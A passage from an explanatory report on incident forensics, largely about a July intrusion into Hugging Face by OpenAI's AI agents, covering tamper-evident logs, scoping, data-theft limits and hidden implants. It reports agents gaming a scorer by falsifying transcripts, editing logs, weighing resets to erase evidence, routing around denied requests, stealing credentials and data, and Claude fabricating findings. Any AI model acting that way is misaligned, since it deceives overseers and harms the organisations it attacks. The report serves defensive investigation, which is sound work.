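The method therefore protects the record of a break-in up to the moment of takeover. This could have been useful in the July intrusion, where OpenAI reports that the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code in one Hugging Face container to administrative access across several clusters. But investigators have to know when the takeover happened, and they may not be able to determine this from the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that an intruder could take over without triggering any entry and then, hours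 later, write entries for a fake attack. Investigators who accepted the fake time would trust everything the intruder had written before it.

An intruder can still erase entries under this method, although the trusted machine can detect it. Preventing deletion requires a medium that can't be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Servers can also store each other's current fingerprints in their logs. If a database server has recorded the web server's fingerprint at entry 900, an intruder who controls only the web server can't rewrite its first 900 entries without contradicting the database server's log.

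*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the machine keeping the log may be untrustworthy from the start. The log is a tree of hashes. With four entries, the machine hashes each entry, combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2 into one hash and those of entries 3 and 4 into another, then hashes these two together to get the top hash. It signs and publishes the new top hash after every entry. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the machine supplies the entry, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. An auditor recomputes the top hash from these and compares it with the published one.

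Doubling the log adds one level to the tree, so 80 million entries need 27 levels. For a log of that size, the prototype's proof that a chosen entry was present took up 3 KB, while a simple chain of hashes might need 800 MB. Another kind of proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. It exposes an intruder who restores an old version and adds different entries to it. The design also lets an organisation delete old entries on an agreed schedule and prove that it removed nothing else.

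Crosby and Wallach observe that tampering with a log goes undetected if nobody examines it. Their design needs at least one auditor whom the intruder can't corrupt. The auditors also need the top hashes that the machine published earlier, because without them the machine could show different histories to different people.

Such a log would have exposed the gaps that container resets left in the July transcripts. If OpenAI had sent a numbered top hash to a separate system after every action, a transcript rolled back from action 500 to action 480 would have failed the next check. Investigators would have known that 20 records were missing, but not what they contained.

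### Falsified and missing transcripts

Hashes and codes can't establish that an entry was true when the machine wrote it. Agents falsified tool records in at least 96 of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts. Those records were false from the start, and codes added afterwards would have shown them as unaltered.

All the falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" and there was no pause. In another, the command should have created a file, but no file appeared. Investigators can likewise check whether the output and timing in other transcripts fit the commands, and whether the commands had their expected effects. The victim's logs are particularly useful for checking effects, since the agent's operator doesn't produce them.

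The agents also had to prepare each falsification, and their transcripts recorded the preparation. An investigator who finds such preparation in a transcript should treat the tool records after it as unconfirmed until another source supports them.

METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but couldn't rule it out. It argues that going from these tests to tampering that hid itself would have required a large advance, and that intermediate cases would probably have turned up. This argument is reasonable for agents that shared their methods on a message board, but it would be weaker for a criminal's agents, which might be instructed to hide their work. The July agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

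METR found altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, but in a report published on the same day as METR's, OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors read some other record, but METR guesses that a scorer would have used transcripts like the ones it received. METR also gives specific examples, so it is safer to assume that agents could alter these transcripts.

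Agents often edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. Some agents realised this, and one noted that the file it could edit was "Not source of truth".

Resets had erased the record of two of the 100 board messages METR sampled. One agent had sent both, and it wrote in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. Some agents considered triggering a reset to get rid of incriminating records. METR saw no sign that any succeeded, but a successful attempt could have erased the evidence that it happened.

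Three more of the sampled messages appeared on the board about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts ended. A background program started by the agent wrote the last one, so the agent itself may have finished by then. Either way, investigators can't treat the end of a transcript as proof that the agent's activity had ended.

### The agent's own account

Investigators should treat an agent's own statements in a transcript as testimony, which can explain a purpose or suggest where to look but needs support from other evidence.

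Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the 2025 espionage campaign. Claude reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. It also kept organised notes throughout the campaign on the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the data it had extracted. Such notes would give an investigator a convenient inventory of the damage, but the inventory would contain some false items and might be incomplete. A false item would do little harm, since replacing a password that nobody stole is only an inconvenience. An omission, or a mistaken statement that the agent changed nothing, could leave the damage in place.

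An agent can also sincerely believe something false, as the July agents did about how OpenAI would score them. Their reasoning may still reflect their aims more reliably than their tool records reflect their actions. METR looked for agents manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it.

One agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It reasoned that using the key this way would be unethical and decided not to, and METR knows of no case in which it did. This suggests that this agent didn't delete any machines. To show the same for the other agents, Hugging Face would need its own records of restarts and deletions, from a system that the key couldn't alter.

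## Deciding which systems to examine when the attack path is new

Copying and checking the memory, disk and logs of one server can take hours, and a large company may have thousands of servers. Investigators therefore have to decide early which systems to examine closely, a step called scoping.

### Searching outward from known traces

The usual method is a loop that starts from indicators of compromise:

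1. List the traces on the first compromised machine, such as the hash of the intruder's program, the address it contacted and the account it used.
2. Search the records of every system for those traces.
3. Examine each machine where the search finds one, and add any new traces to the list.
4. Repeat until a search turns up no new machines.

Suppose responders find a script on a web server that contacts an unfamiliar address. Network records show a mail server contacting the same address. The mail server holds a second script, whose hash also appears on two laptops. The next search finds nothing, so they set the scope at four machines.

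The loop depends on compromised machines having traces in common. Let *c* be the average number of other compromised machines that share a trace with any given one, and suppose these links fall at random among a large number of compromised machines. The loop can reach a large share of them only if *c* is above 1. With *c* = 3, a loop that starts from one machine usually finds about 94% of them. If *c* is below 1, it finds about 1 / (1 − *c*) machines on average. With *c* = 0.5 that is two machines, whether the intruder is on 40 or 400. In both cases the loop ends when a search finds nothing new, so responders can't tell from that result whether they found nearly all the compromised machines or very few.

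People tend to reuse their tools because writing new ones takes time, which keeps *c* high. But an agent can write a new tool for each machine in seconds. In the July intrusion, Hatagale counts more than 100 single-use web addresses that carried commands and results, and Swarm traces found hundreds of encoding formats, so copies of one script could look completely different. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) reports that the agents enrolled devices in Hugging Face's private network (VPN) 181 times, using a setting that kept each device's identity in memory, not on disk. The security company Elastic warns that when command channels keep moving, they rarely leave a web domain that stays useful as an indicator.

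Agents also try several routes at once. On 11 July they used three techniques against Hugging Face's dataset workers, the servers that process uploaded datasets. According to OpenAI, one read local files, another read a fragment of a worker's memory, and the third ran commands. A search for the scripts that agents ran would miss a worker if they had only read its memory.

These agents still left many common traces. They ran a control script on worker after worker, and it sent results to the same public dataset every few seconds. OpenAI's count of affected workers grew as more of these reports were found. The loop would probably have worked well here, although it could have missed a worker where the script crashed before reporting.

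Searching for an intruder's tools works less well once the intruder switches to stolen credentials, because there may be no tool to find. In Sysdig's May 2026 case, Zero Hunt reports, the attacker used two stolen cloud credentials through a pool of 11 internet addresses and fetched a private sign-in key from a cloud secret store. If the requests were spread evenly, a search for one address would find only about 9% of them. Searching the cloud log for the two credentials would find many more, but would trace the attacker only as far as the sign-in key. Later use of that key might appear only in another server's log, as an ordinary sign-in.

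Fast attacks make the loop's weaknesses worse. The attacker in that case stole the database in under an hour. If each pass takes three hours, responders who noticed the break-in immediately would have started their second pass at least two hours after the theft. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes another Sysdig case, in which an AI-assisted attacker gained administrator rights in under 10 minutes and compromised 19 cloud identities. In July the agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to go from their first foothold to full control of machines in a Hugging Face cluster, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Delinea adds that they signed in to an internal database six minutes later.

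### Starting from what the intruder could reach

The alternative is to scope by reach, meaning everything the intruder could have touched with the access it had, whether or not it did. Investigators draw a graph of the organisation's machines, identities and secrets. An arrow from A to B means anyone who controls A can use B or take control of it. For instance, a server has an arrow to each password stored on it, and each password has an arrow to the systems it opens.

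Investigators list the first foothold and everything the intruder could have reached from it, then do the same for each new item until the list stops growing. They remove an item only if complete records that the intruder couldn't have altered show that the intruder didn't use it. They can then also remove anything the intruder could have reached only through that item. A server with no logs stays on the list, whereas an indicator search tends to miss it because no trace points to it.

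In a simplified version of the route Delinea traces through Hugging Face, an agent runs code on a worker and obtains the identity of its node, the machine that hosts it. The agent uses that identity to read a secret store, then uses keys from the store to copy source code. It leaves the same script on two workers but writes a new tool for the node, and it uses the stolen keys on an outside machine with a new address.

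| System | Way in | Indicator search | Available records | Scoping by reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | First foothold | Examine | Intruder's script | Examine |
| Worker 2 | Same node | Examine | Same script | Examine |
| Worker 3 | Same node | Skip | A log on the node, which the intruder could edit | Examine |
| Node | Credentials available to worker 1 | Skip | The same editable log | Examine |
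| Secret store | Node's identity | Skip | Central log: the node read every key | Examine |
| Customer database | Key in the store | Skip | Complete separate log: every connection matches a genuine request | Strike out |
| Backup storage | Key in the store | Skip | None, because it doesn't log reads | Examine |
| Source code | Two keys in the store | Skip | A copy made from an unknown address | Examine |
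| Build server | Runs code from the repository | Skip | Complete separate log: only reviewed jobs | Strike out |
| Public website | Only through the build server | Skip | None needed | Strike out |

The indicator search leads investigators to two systems. Scoping by reach starts with ten and narrows them to seven, including five that the indicator search missed. The intruder certainly used three of those five: the node, the secret store and the source code. Investigators still don't know whether the intruder used worker 3 or the backup storage, and if nobody can settle this, the final report has to list them as unresolved.

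Some systems check both where a request comes from and who sent it. Network restrictions protected Hugging Face's repositories, so the agents used a stolen VPN key to get inside the network and another credential to read the source code. When agents share what they find, investigators have to pool everything the agents held before tracing which systems they could reach. One agent with the VPN key and another with the repository credential can reach the code together, though neither could alone. OpenAI describes an agent that used a credential it had found on the shared message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

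A graph based on known permissions omits routes that depend on unknown flaws. For example, few companies would have drawn an arrow from a public dataset upload to administrator rights over their clusters. If an intruder has already found new flaws, as the July agents did in OpenAI's Artifactory software, investigators can add an arrow wherever one system can send network requests to another. This makes the list of systems to examine much longer, but investigators don't have to know every flaw in advance.

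Investigators also need a starting time. OpenAI dates the first confirmed command on a Hugging Face worker to 16:07 UTC on 11 July, whereas Delinea dates a command that read a worker's access token to 10:10. Until someone resolves the difference, the earlier time is safer to use. Agents at OpenAI had also used leaked Hugging Face credentials in May, and on 26 May they set up a web relay on the company's site. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion, but a search that started on 9 July wouldn't cover it.

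### The reach of the July agents

OpenAI counted 41 workers on which agents ran code. Investigators who included every worker the agents could have reached would also examine all the others that used the same flawed loader, since any of them could have processed a malicious dataset.

The gap between confirmed use and reach is wider for the clusters. An agent used a stolen credential for Hugging Face's access broker, an internal service that connects users to clusters, to list about 54 destinations. OpenAI confirms administrator-level access to one connected cluster and the creation of a highly privileged pod in another. Delinea reports that the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second and reached most of the clusters that accepted the same credential. Under reach-based scoping, all of these destinations stay on the list until records rule them out. Some may be easy to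 rule out because they never accepted the credential. For the rest, the logs are harder to interpret because requests from an agent and from the real broker carry the same identity.

The secret object with 136 keys adds the most to the list of systems to examine. The agents read all the keys at once, and two of the keys, the VPN key and the broker credential, gave them access to much of the later route. The other 134 keys are also starting points, though an investigator following known activity might overlook them. If each of these gave access to three different systems, they would add 402 systems to the list.

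The agents also stole a key that could sign identity tokens, so they could reach every account for which Hugging Face would accept such a token. Delinea reports that investigators saw the agents use forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that an agent used one to download a private file from a user's account. Investigators who examined every account the agents could reach would have included that user's account, whichever report came first.

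OpenAI had a similar problem on its own systems. On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A full examination would therefore cover that tool as well as the systems it monitored.

### What a denied request proves

Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. Each denial is good evidence that a specific request by one identity failed at that time. It doesn't show that the store stayed closed to other identities, other routes or later attempts.

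The July agents often succeeded after a refusal:

- A Hugging Face filter rejected a request for the address where cloud machines obtain their own credentials. Agents later ran code inside a worker and read the credentials from there.
- One agent tried to read a cluster's secrets and the cluster refused. Agents in other test runs read cluster secrets with different access.
- Three attempts to reach the internet through OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server failed on 6 July. Agents got through about 35 hours later.
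- On 19 July a pod failed to attach a copy of a machine's disk. A second pod attached it shortly afterwards.

A long list of denials is also less reassuring when the intruder can try many routes with little effort. If each route has an independent 2% chance of working, an intruder who tries 100 routes has an 87% chance of at least one success. To remove a secret store from the list of systems to examine, investigators need a complete log of requests to it by every route, showing that none of the intruder's requests succeeded. The 84 denials would be part of that log but can't replace it.

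Denied requests are still useful for finding the intruder. Each one shows that the intruder got far enough to make the request, and it usually reveals an identity the intruder controls. Investigators should add this identity to the graph as a starting point. Elastic recommends alerts for denied cluster requests from service accounts that don't normally make them.

### Separating real effects from failures and decoys

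Hugging Face found that most of the 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026). Others only looked dangerous. To sort them, an analyst asks whether the target existed, whether it accepted the request, and whether it then changed anything or returned any data. The target's own records are the best source for all three answers.

In the case Hackread describes, the attacker's script tried to connect to invented cloud accounts, including one numbered 123456789012. An analyst can remove an account from the list of systems to examine after confirming that it doesn't exist, but should keep the identity that made the request on the list.

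A dry run is a request to simulate an action without carrying it out. Hatagale reports that every destructive command the July agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud provider was a dry run, and that access controls blocked all the real changes they attempted there. The agents still created pods in the clusters, which have separate controls. Amazon's cloud returns an error for every dry run, with one code if the real action would have worked and another if it wouldn't. The first code is evidence that the intruder could have carried out the action, even though nothing changed.

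A failed plan can also affect systems. On 13 July agents proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Nobody merged it, and it never reached a released product. But the proposal triggered an automatic build job, which ran the agents' code and sent a signal over the network. An analyst who labelled the episode a failed attempt could miss the machine that ran the job.

Repeated commands need similar care. Elastic lists repeating an action that already succeeded as a sign of agents that work in parallel or lose track of earlier steps. If two agents each create an access token with the same command, an investigator who deletes the second log entry as a duplicate would miss one of the tokens.

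### Paying for a wide scope

Examining 400 systems at four hours each takes 1,600 hours, or about a month for a team of ten. Rebuilding every system the intruder could have reached can be faster, but is also expensive. Cross (2026) writes in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that the intrusion forced the company to rebuild about a third of its systems.

Investigators can reduce the work by starting with systems that many routes pass through. In the example, one complete log from the build server also removed the website from the list. They can run an indicator search at the same time, since it is fast and often finds the machines that need isolating first. But if one credential gives administrator rights everywhere, as the broker's nearly did, the intruder can reach most of the organisation. The length of the list then depends mostly on how many systems have complete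 logs stored outside the intruder's control.

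## Testing the claim that no data was taken

Suppose an intruder signs in to a file server with an account that can read 4,000 files, opens 30 of them, packs 12 into an archive and tries to upload it, but the connection fails. The company could report that the intruder had access to 4,000 files, opened 30, copied 12, or got no data out. Each would be true, but a customer who heard only one could badly misjudge what happened.

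Accounts of the July intrusion have mixed up these events. SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing the security of AI systems, attributes to Hugging Face the statement that "no user data was taken". But in the timeline passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reports that the intruder accessed five customer datasets and read records tied to search queries. The private file that, according to OpenAI, an agent downloaded from a user's account was also user data.

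### Four events and the records that show them

| Event | Best record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder could reach the data | Permissions of every account and key the intruder held | Whether the intruder used them |
| The intruder opened it | Read logs from the storage service or database | Whether the intruder kept a copy |
| The intruder copied it | Archives and export files on the server, logs of commands and backups | Whether the copy went anywhere |
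| The copy left the organisation | Network flow records, gateway logs, upload logs | What the copy contained |

Ruling out an early event usually rules out the later ones, because an intruder normally can't copy a file without opening it. Backups are an exception. An intruder can copy a stored image of a whole disk without opening any file on the original server, so that server's read log stays empty. HiddenLayer found that the July agents had a tool for examining stored disk images.

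When an agent works remotely, opening a file and taking it are often the same event. If the agent runs a command that prints a file, the contents travel to the agent and remain in the operator's transcript. The first technique that worked against Hugging Face's dataset servers made a server return its own local files, so each successful read also took data. Data can still be read without being taken if a script runs on the victim's machine and sends back only part of what it reads. For example, a script might search 1,000 documents for one word and return three matches.

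An archive left on a server is good evidence of copying, and its list of contents shows which files the intruder chose. Finding no archive is weak evidence that nothing was copied, because an intruder can send files one at a time or build the archive in a container that the platform later discards.

An intruder may try to keep a transfer out of the network records. Tailscale (2026), the company that makes the private-network software Hugging Face used, explains that the agents ran the software with an option that stops a device from sending its own logs. Tailscale's network flow logs cover both ends of a connection, so the machine an agent contacted would still log the traffic. A connection logged at only one end is a warning sign. These records exist only if the customer switched on flow logs before the intrusion.

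### When nobody logged the reads

Many cloud services leave read logging off by default because it costs money. By default, Amazon's cloud logs when someone fetches a password from its secrets service, but not when someone reads a particular file from its storage service. Google's cloud leaves read logs off for most services, and the main exception is its data warehouse, BigQuery. On Microsoft's Azure, the storage service doesn't log reads until the customer creates a setting for it.

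Database logs have similar gaps. PostgreSQL doesn't log ordinary queries unless an administrator enables this. The July agents read a MongoDB database, according to noze. By default, MongoDB logs only operations that take longer than a tenth of a second, so a quick lookup of a few valuable records may leave no entry. Even a full query log usually contains the text of each query but not the data it returned.

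Suppose a company stores 50,000 customer documents and an intruder had a key to all of them for two days. If a complete read log shows that the intruder opened 12, the company can tell the owners of those 12. Without a read log, the company can truthfully report "no evidence that the intruder opened any documents" no matter how many the intruder opened. It can establish only that the intruder could have opened all 50,000. If the company turns on logging on the third day, the log will include only reads from then on.

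Investigators can sometimes fill part of the gap from other records. If the storage service encrypts files with keys from a separate key service, reading a file can trigger a request for its key, and Amazon logs those requests by default. But a common cost-saving option reuses one key for many files, which removes most of these entries. Usage reports kept for billing also count requests. If the report shows 3,000 reads over the weekend and the company's own application accounts for 2,960, the intruder opened at most 40 documents by that route, though the report doesn't show which ones.

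### An upper limit from outgoing traffic

Investigators who can't tell what an intruder read may still be able to limit how much left. They add up the data that a system sent out during the intrusion and subtract the traffic they can match to legitimate activity. Call the remainder *U*. If the intruder could shrink the data by a factor *r* before sending it, then the amount of original data that left by the measured routes is at most

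*r* × *U*

A hypothetical 2 GB database holds records for a million customers, at about 2,000 bytes each. Its server sent out 41 GB over the weekend of the break-in, and investigators match all but 150 MB of that to genuine requests.

| What the intruder might have taken | Size when sent | Fits in 150 MB? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole database, uncompressed | 2,000 MB | No |
| The whole database, compressed to a fifth | 400 MB | No |
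| The whole database, compressed to a fifteenth | 133 MB | Yes |
| Complete records of 70,000 customers, uncompressed | 140 MB | Yes |
| Every customer's email address and scrambled password, at 100 bytes each | 100 MB | Yes |
| Access keys of the 5,000 largest customers, at 40 bytes each | 0.2 MB | Yes |

The traffic rules out a full uncompressed copy. It also rules out a full compressed copy unless the database shrinks by a factor of more than 13. Investigators can measure this factor by compressing a copy of the database with the best available tools. If the compressed copy is 400 MB, the intruder could have taken roughly three-eighths of the data, which could include everything most valuable to a thief.

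The most valuable part of a database is often small. Zero Hunt reports that in the attack Sysdig observed in May 2026, the intruder took a database's full schema (the description of its tables) and its credentials table in only eight short sessions. An upper limit on the number of bytes that left the network would have to be very low to rule out a theft like this.

The calculation also depends on how investigators subtract the legitimate traffic. In the example, they matched it one connection at a time. If they had instead subtracted the average for earlier weekends, and weekend traffic normally varied by 5%, the uncertainty would be about 2 GB, which is enough to hide the transfer of the entire database.

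Encryption barely changes the size of a transfer, but it makes the matching harder because it hides the contents. An encrypted 90 MB transfer could be a software update or a customer list, and investigators have to leave it in *U* unless a record on the sending machine explains it.

Traffic counts can miss small transfers entirely, because some network equipment records only one packet in 1,000 to reduce processing load. The 5,000 access keys in the example would take up about 140 packets, so equipment that samples at random would have an 87% chance of missing all of them. A flow log with a missing minute also can't rule out that the 2 GB database was copied, since a connection of one gigabit per second can carry that much in 16 seconds.

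Measuring outgoing data at the database server can tighten the limit. If the intruder could only send queries to the database, the answers usually left that server uncompressed, so investigators can set *r* to about 1. An intruder who ran programs on the server could have compressed the data first. Neither this measurement nor one at the victim's gateway covers a backup held elsewhere. If the intruder shared a disk copy with an outside account at the same cloud provider, the data could have moved inside the provider's network without crossing the gateway. Investigators have to look for that sharing in the log of administrative actions.

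### What the agents took in July

The five customer datasets had names and files that suggested a connection to ExploitGym, the set of hacking tests the agents were taking, or to CyberGym, an earlier set. Hugging Face had first made a firmer claim, quoted by skybrian, that the datasets held the "challenge solutions" themselves. Dubach dates the change to 30 July and notes that the figure of five covers only customer content, which is much less than everything the agents reached.

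OpenAI confirms several thefts in more detail:

- Agents downloaded a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset.
- An agent running code in a customer's container on Modal downloaded a private 731 MB CyberGym file. That evening an agent downloaded the same file again, using OpenAI's Artifactory software store as a relay.
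- One agent copied a small set of rows from a private dataset into a public one, and another read ten protected rows from a different dataset.
- Agents downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code.

Some of these items may overlap with the five customer datasets, so adding them together could count the same data twice. The agents also took credentials, which matter mainly because they could be used to regain access.

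The archive was split into five encrypted parts, each about 3.2 MB if they were roughly equal in size. An alert for transfers above 100 MB would have caught the 731 MB file but missed all five parts. Investigators could still work out what the parts contained if they had the agents' own record of making them.

HiddenLayer found more of Hugging Face's internal material in the two public repositories it studied. One file held 55 groups of settings from the company's servers, including how an internal service created access passes for its source code. Another record contained five complete files left from an earlier security test by an AI agent, including the agent's private notes and error log. The settings contained no customer data, so a statement limited to customer data would leave them out, even though they would help a future attacker.

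The evidence about the internal database is weaker than some summaries suggest. noze writes that network flow logs "rule out bulk extraction". Dubach makes the narrower, safer claim that Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from the nodes it examined, and adds that this doesn't mean nothing left the environment. OpenAI reports that the agents' control script uploaded limited database results from Hugging Face's servers to a public dataset, so some of the database's contents did leave. Flow logs could support the claim that no large copy left if they covered every route from the database. To check this, an outsider would need to know the database's size, the unexplained traffic from each machine that could read it, and which machines the investigators left out.

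### Data hidden in ordinary traffic

Investigators often begin a search for stolen data by comparing outgoing connections with lists of suspicious addresses. This would have found little in July, because the agents moved data through public text- and file-sharing services whose addresses have a good reputation and which staff at many companies use every day. As noze points out, the agents never set up a server of their own.

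The agents also used Hugging Face's own public datasets to carry results. A list of outside addresses doesn't help when a server writes to its own company's platform, and an agent's download from there looks like a customer fetching a file. Such traffic can also make the upper limit on data taken too low, because an investigator might count it as legitimate and subtract it. In the earlier example, the investigator could easily include 300 MB sent to the company's own file-sharing service in the matched traffic.

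According to Hatagale, some of the agents' traffic passed through exit points of Hugging Face's private network, so an outside service would have seen a Hugging Face address as the source. OpenAI says another agent had a public screenshot service return stolen data as an image, then read the text from it. A filter that searches outgoing text for customer names or keys would not detect them in an image.

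A better method is to check whether each machine had a reason to send the data it sent. A server that processes datasets should write to only a few destinations, and investigators can examine every write to anywhere else, whatever the destination's reputation. On the victim's own platform, they can look for new public datasets, accounts that suddenly began uploading encrypted files, and internal servers writing to a customer's storage. This takes longer than comparing addresses with a list of reported ones, but it doesn't require that someone has already reported the destination.

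### Planted records and leaked copies

Decoys can help a company detect data theft, but only if it plants them before the intrusion. One kind is a false record that no legitimate user needs, such as an invented customer with an email address that appears nowhere else. If mail arrives at that address, somebody probably has a copy of the customer list. Another kind is an access key that looks real but opens nothing and triggers an alert when anyone tries it.

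An alert from a decoy record is strong evidence of theft once investigators have ruled out staff and automatic tools. The absence of an alert is harder to interpret, because an alert occurs only if the intruder takes a decoy and then uses it in a way the company can see. Suppose a company hides 20 invented customers among a million real ones as decoys. An intruder who takes 100,000 records at random has an 88% chance of taking at least one decoy, but one who takes 1,000 has only a 2% chance. Even an intruder who takes the whole list may never write to anyone on it. If only 30% of intruders who took the whole list used the addresses within a year, 70% of these thefts would produce no alert in that time.

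The July agents show why the type of decoy matters. They were looking for test answers and had no reason to email customers, so invented email addresses would probably have triggered no alert, however much the agents took. Decoy keys would have been more likely to trigger one. OpenAI describes an agent that found 14 exposed user credentials and confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face before it shared the credentials with other agents. A decoy among them would probably have triggered an alert at the first check. If it hadn't, that would have been some evidence that the agents hadn't found where it was stored, but it would have shown nothing about data kept elsewhere.

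A false test answer would have best matched what these agents were after. An agent that submitted it would have revealed that somebody had copied the answer file, but only to OpenAI, which was running the test. Hugging Face would have learned of the copying only if OpenAI passed the information on.

After an intrusion, companies also search criminal marketplaces, file-sharing sites and public code repositories for leaked copies. Finding none is stronger evidence that no data was taken if the intruder wanted a ransom, because such a criminal has a reason to publish samples, usually within weeks. A spy has a reason to keep the data private, and an agent looking for test answers has no reason to sell it.

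Searches can also miss encrypted copies, because investigators usually look for distinctive text or a file's hash, and encryption changes both. A search for the original 16 MB archive would not have found its five encrypted parts on Hugging Face's own site. Investigators who recover those parts can search for their hashes as well, but those hashes would not match a copy that another agent had encrypted with a different key.

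In July, an outside company, HiddenLayer, found the two public repositories through its monitoring during the incident, and anyone else who found them could have downloaded the files. Removing the repositories doesn't remove every copy, because Hugging Face had automatically sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where subscribers can still obtain them. OpenAI also found that agents had kept data from Hugging Face in an outside storage account from 9 to 13 July. Others besides the agents may have taken the data, so investigators need the download logs for each place where a copy was public.

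## Searching machines for hidden programs

Investigators can know exactly which data left the network and still not know whether the intruder installed a program to take more later. To look for one, they need to know where a program can hide on a machine, and they need search methods whose results the program can't falsify.

### Where an implant can sit

The usual checklist is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. Y-Security's *TA0003 Persistence*, an April 2025 copy of the catalogue's persistence category, lists 23 techniques. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense counts 14 variants of one of them, running a program automatically at boot or sign-in. Some others, such as giving an account extra permissions, need no program.

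| Location | Example | What starts it | What it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up entries and scheduled tasks | A nightly task that runs the intruder's script | The operating system | A restart |
| Web server files | A web shell, a page that runs any command sent to it | A web request from the intruder | A restart, new passwords |
| Kernel modules (additions to the core of the operating system) | A driver that hides files and programs | The operating system | A restart |
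| Boot files and firmware | Code that runs before the operating system | The machine's own start-up sequence | A restart; firmware can also survive a new disk |
| Container images | An altered template for new containers | The platform, whenever it starts a container | Deleting every running container |
| Cluster controllers | An instruction to keep a program running on every machine | The controller | Replacing any one machine |

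Investigators can find every machine in a cluster clean and still miss what will reinfect them. The datasets that carried the July agents' instructions posed a similar risk, because until Hugging Face closed the flaw, any new worker that processed one could have run the instructions again. Swarm traces also reports that agents uploaded vulnerable container images to Docker Hub, a public image library. An image with an unrepaired flaw may contain no implant but can still give an intruder a way into any system that runs it.

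### Listing everything that starts automatically

To make a complete listing, investigators need a copy of the disk and a list of every place where the operating system and the main applications look for programs to start. They check each place, follow each entry to the file it runs, and find out which product or person put it there. They then list the entries that nobody can explain.

Fifty similar servers with 400 entries each have 20,000 entries in total. If 390 are the same on every server, investigators can check those once and then the other 10 on each server, which makes 890 checks. They shouldn't skip the common entries, because an intruder who reached all 50 servers could have added the same one everywhere.

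Reviewers can also accept a malicious entry as normal. ManageEngine's *What is Persistence (TA0003)?* says that persistence mechanisms often look identical to legitimate parts of the system. The listing also misses web shells, which don't start automatically, and doesn't show when a genuine entry runs a program the intruder has modified.

### Comparing files with a baseline

Comparing files with a baseline can reveal both the web shell and the modified program. Investigators get hashes for every file from a sound backup or from the software's maker. They then attach a copy of the suspect disk to a clean machine, hash the copy's files and list every file that is new, missing or different. On a server with 200,000 files, this list might contain 1,500. If logs, customer data and approved updates account for 1,440 of them, someone has to examine the other 60.

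Comparing a machine's files with a baseline misses implants that exist only in memory and any that predate the baseline. Investigators also tend to exclude folders whose contents change every day, so they may miss an implant there. The comparison can fail completely if it runs on the suspect machine, as customers of the software company Ivanti found in 2024.

### The Ivanti integrity checker

Ivanti Connect Secure is a gateway that employees use to reach their company's internal network remotely. Its Integrity Checker Tool compares hashes of the gateway's files with a list of expected values. When intruders began breaking into these gateways through newly discovered flaws, customers relied on the tool to check whether they were affected.

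In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in four other countries warned against relying on Ivanti's integrity checker to detect intrusions. According to CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024), responders had found web shells on gateways where the checker reported no mismatched files. Both the built-in version and the external version then in use had failed to detect the compromise. Intruders had also overwritten files, changed timestamps and returned gateways to a "clean state".

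CISA then tested a virtual gateway on an isolated network. Its researchers used the flaws to take full control and kept it through factory resets and upgrades, while the checkers showed a clean installation. The code that kept their access was on an encrypted part of the disk, which customers couldn't easily decrypt and compare with a clean copy. CISA advised customers to assume that a sophisticated intruder might lie dormant on a gateway after a reset.

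Ivanti replied that nobody had seen the laboratory technique in a real attack, and that an intruder who tried it remotely would lose the connection to the gateway. It considered customers safe if they had installed the security updates and either successfully reset their hardware or deployed a new virtual gateway. Mandiant, a security company that investigated the attacks, had seen a few attempts to survive a factory reset, but all had failed because the malware didn't account for a mismatched encryption key.

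That evidence supports Ivanti's claim about resets, although the malware's authors could fix such a mistake. The reply doesn't explain the web shells, which CISA found during real investigations. Ivanti says the checker provides a snapshot, is designed to focus on known threats, and may miss an intruder who has restored the clean state. Two days before CISA's warning, Ivanti had released a new external version that gives customers readable copies of new and changed files to examine.

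Ivanti's checker did better in the next wave of attacks, which exploited a flaw disclosed in January 2025. An Ivanti spokesperson called it "effective in identifying compromise" through that flaw, according to The Record's *Chinese spies targeting new Ivanti vulnerability, Mandiant says*. Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* that Ivanti and its customers found the break-ins with the checker and other monitoring tools.

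However, these intruders had tried to defeat the checker. They changed files, computed the new hashes and wrote them into the list of expected hashes. One program then signed the altered list with a key it had just made. Another blocked upgrades and showed the administrator a fake progress bar, so the old software and its backdoors stayed in place. Wolfram and colleagues advise customers to check how many steps a scan reports, because a scan on a compromised gateway had completed only a few.

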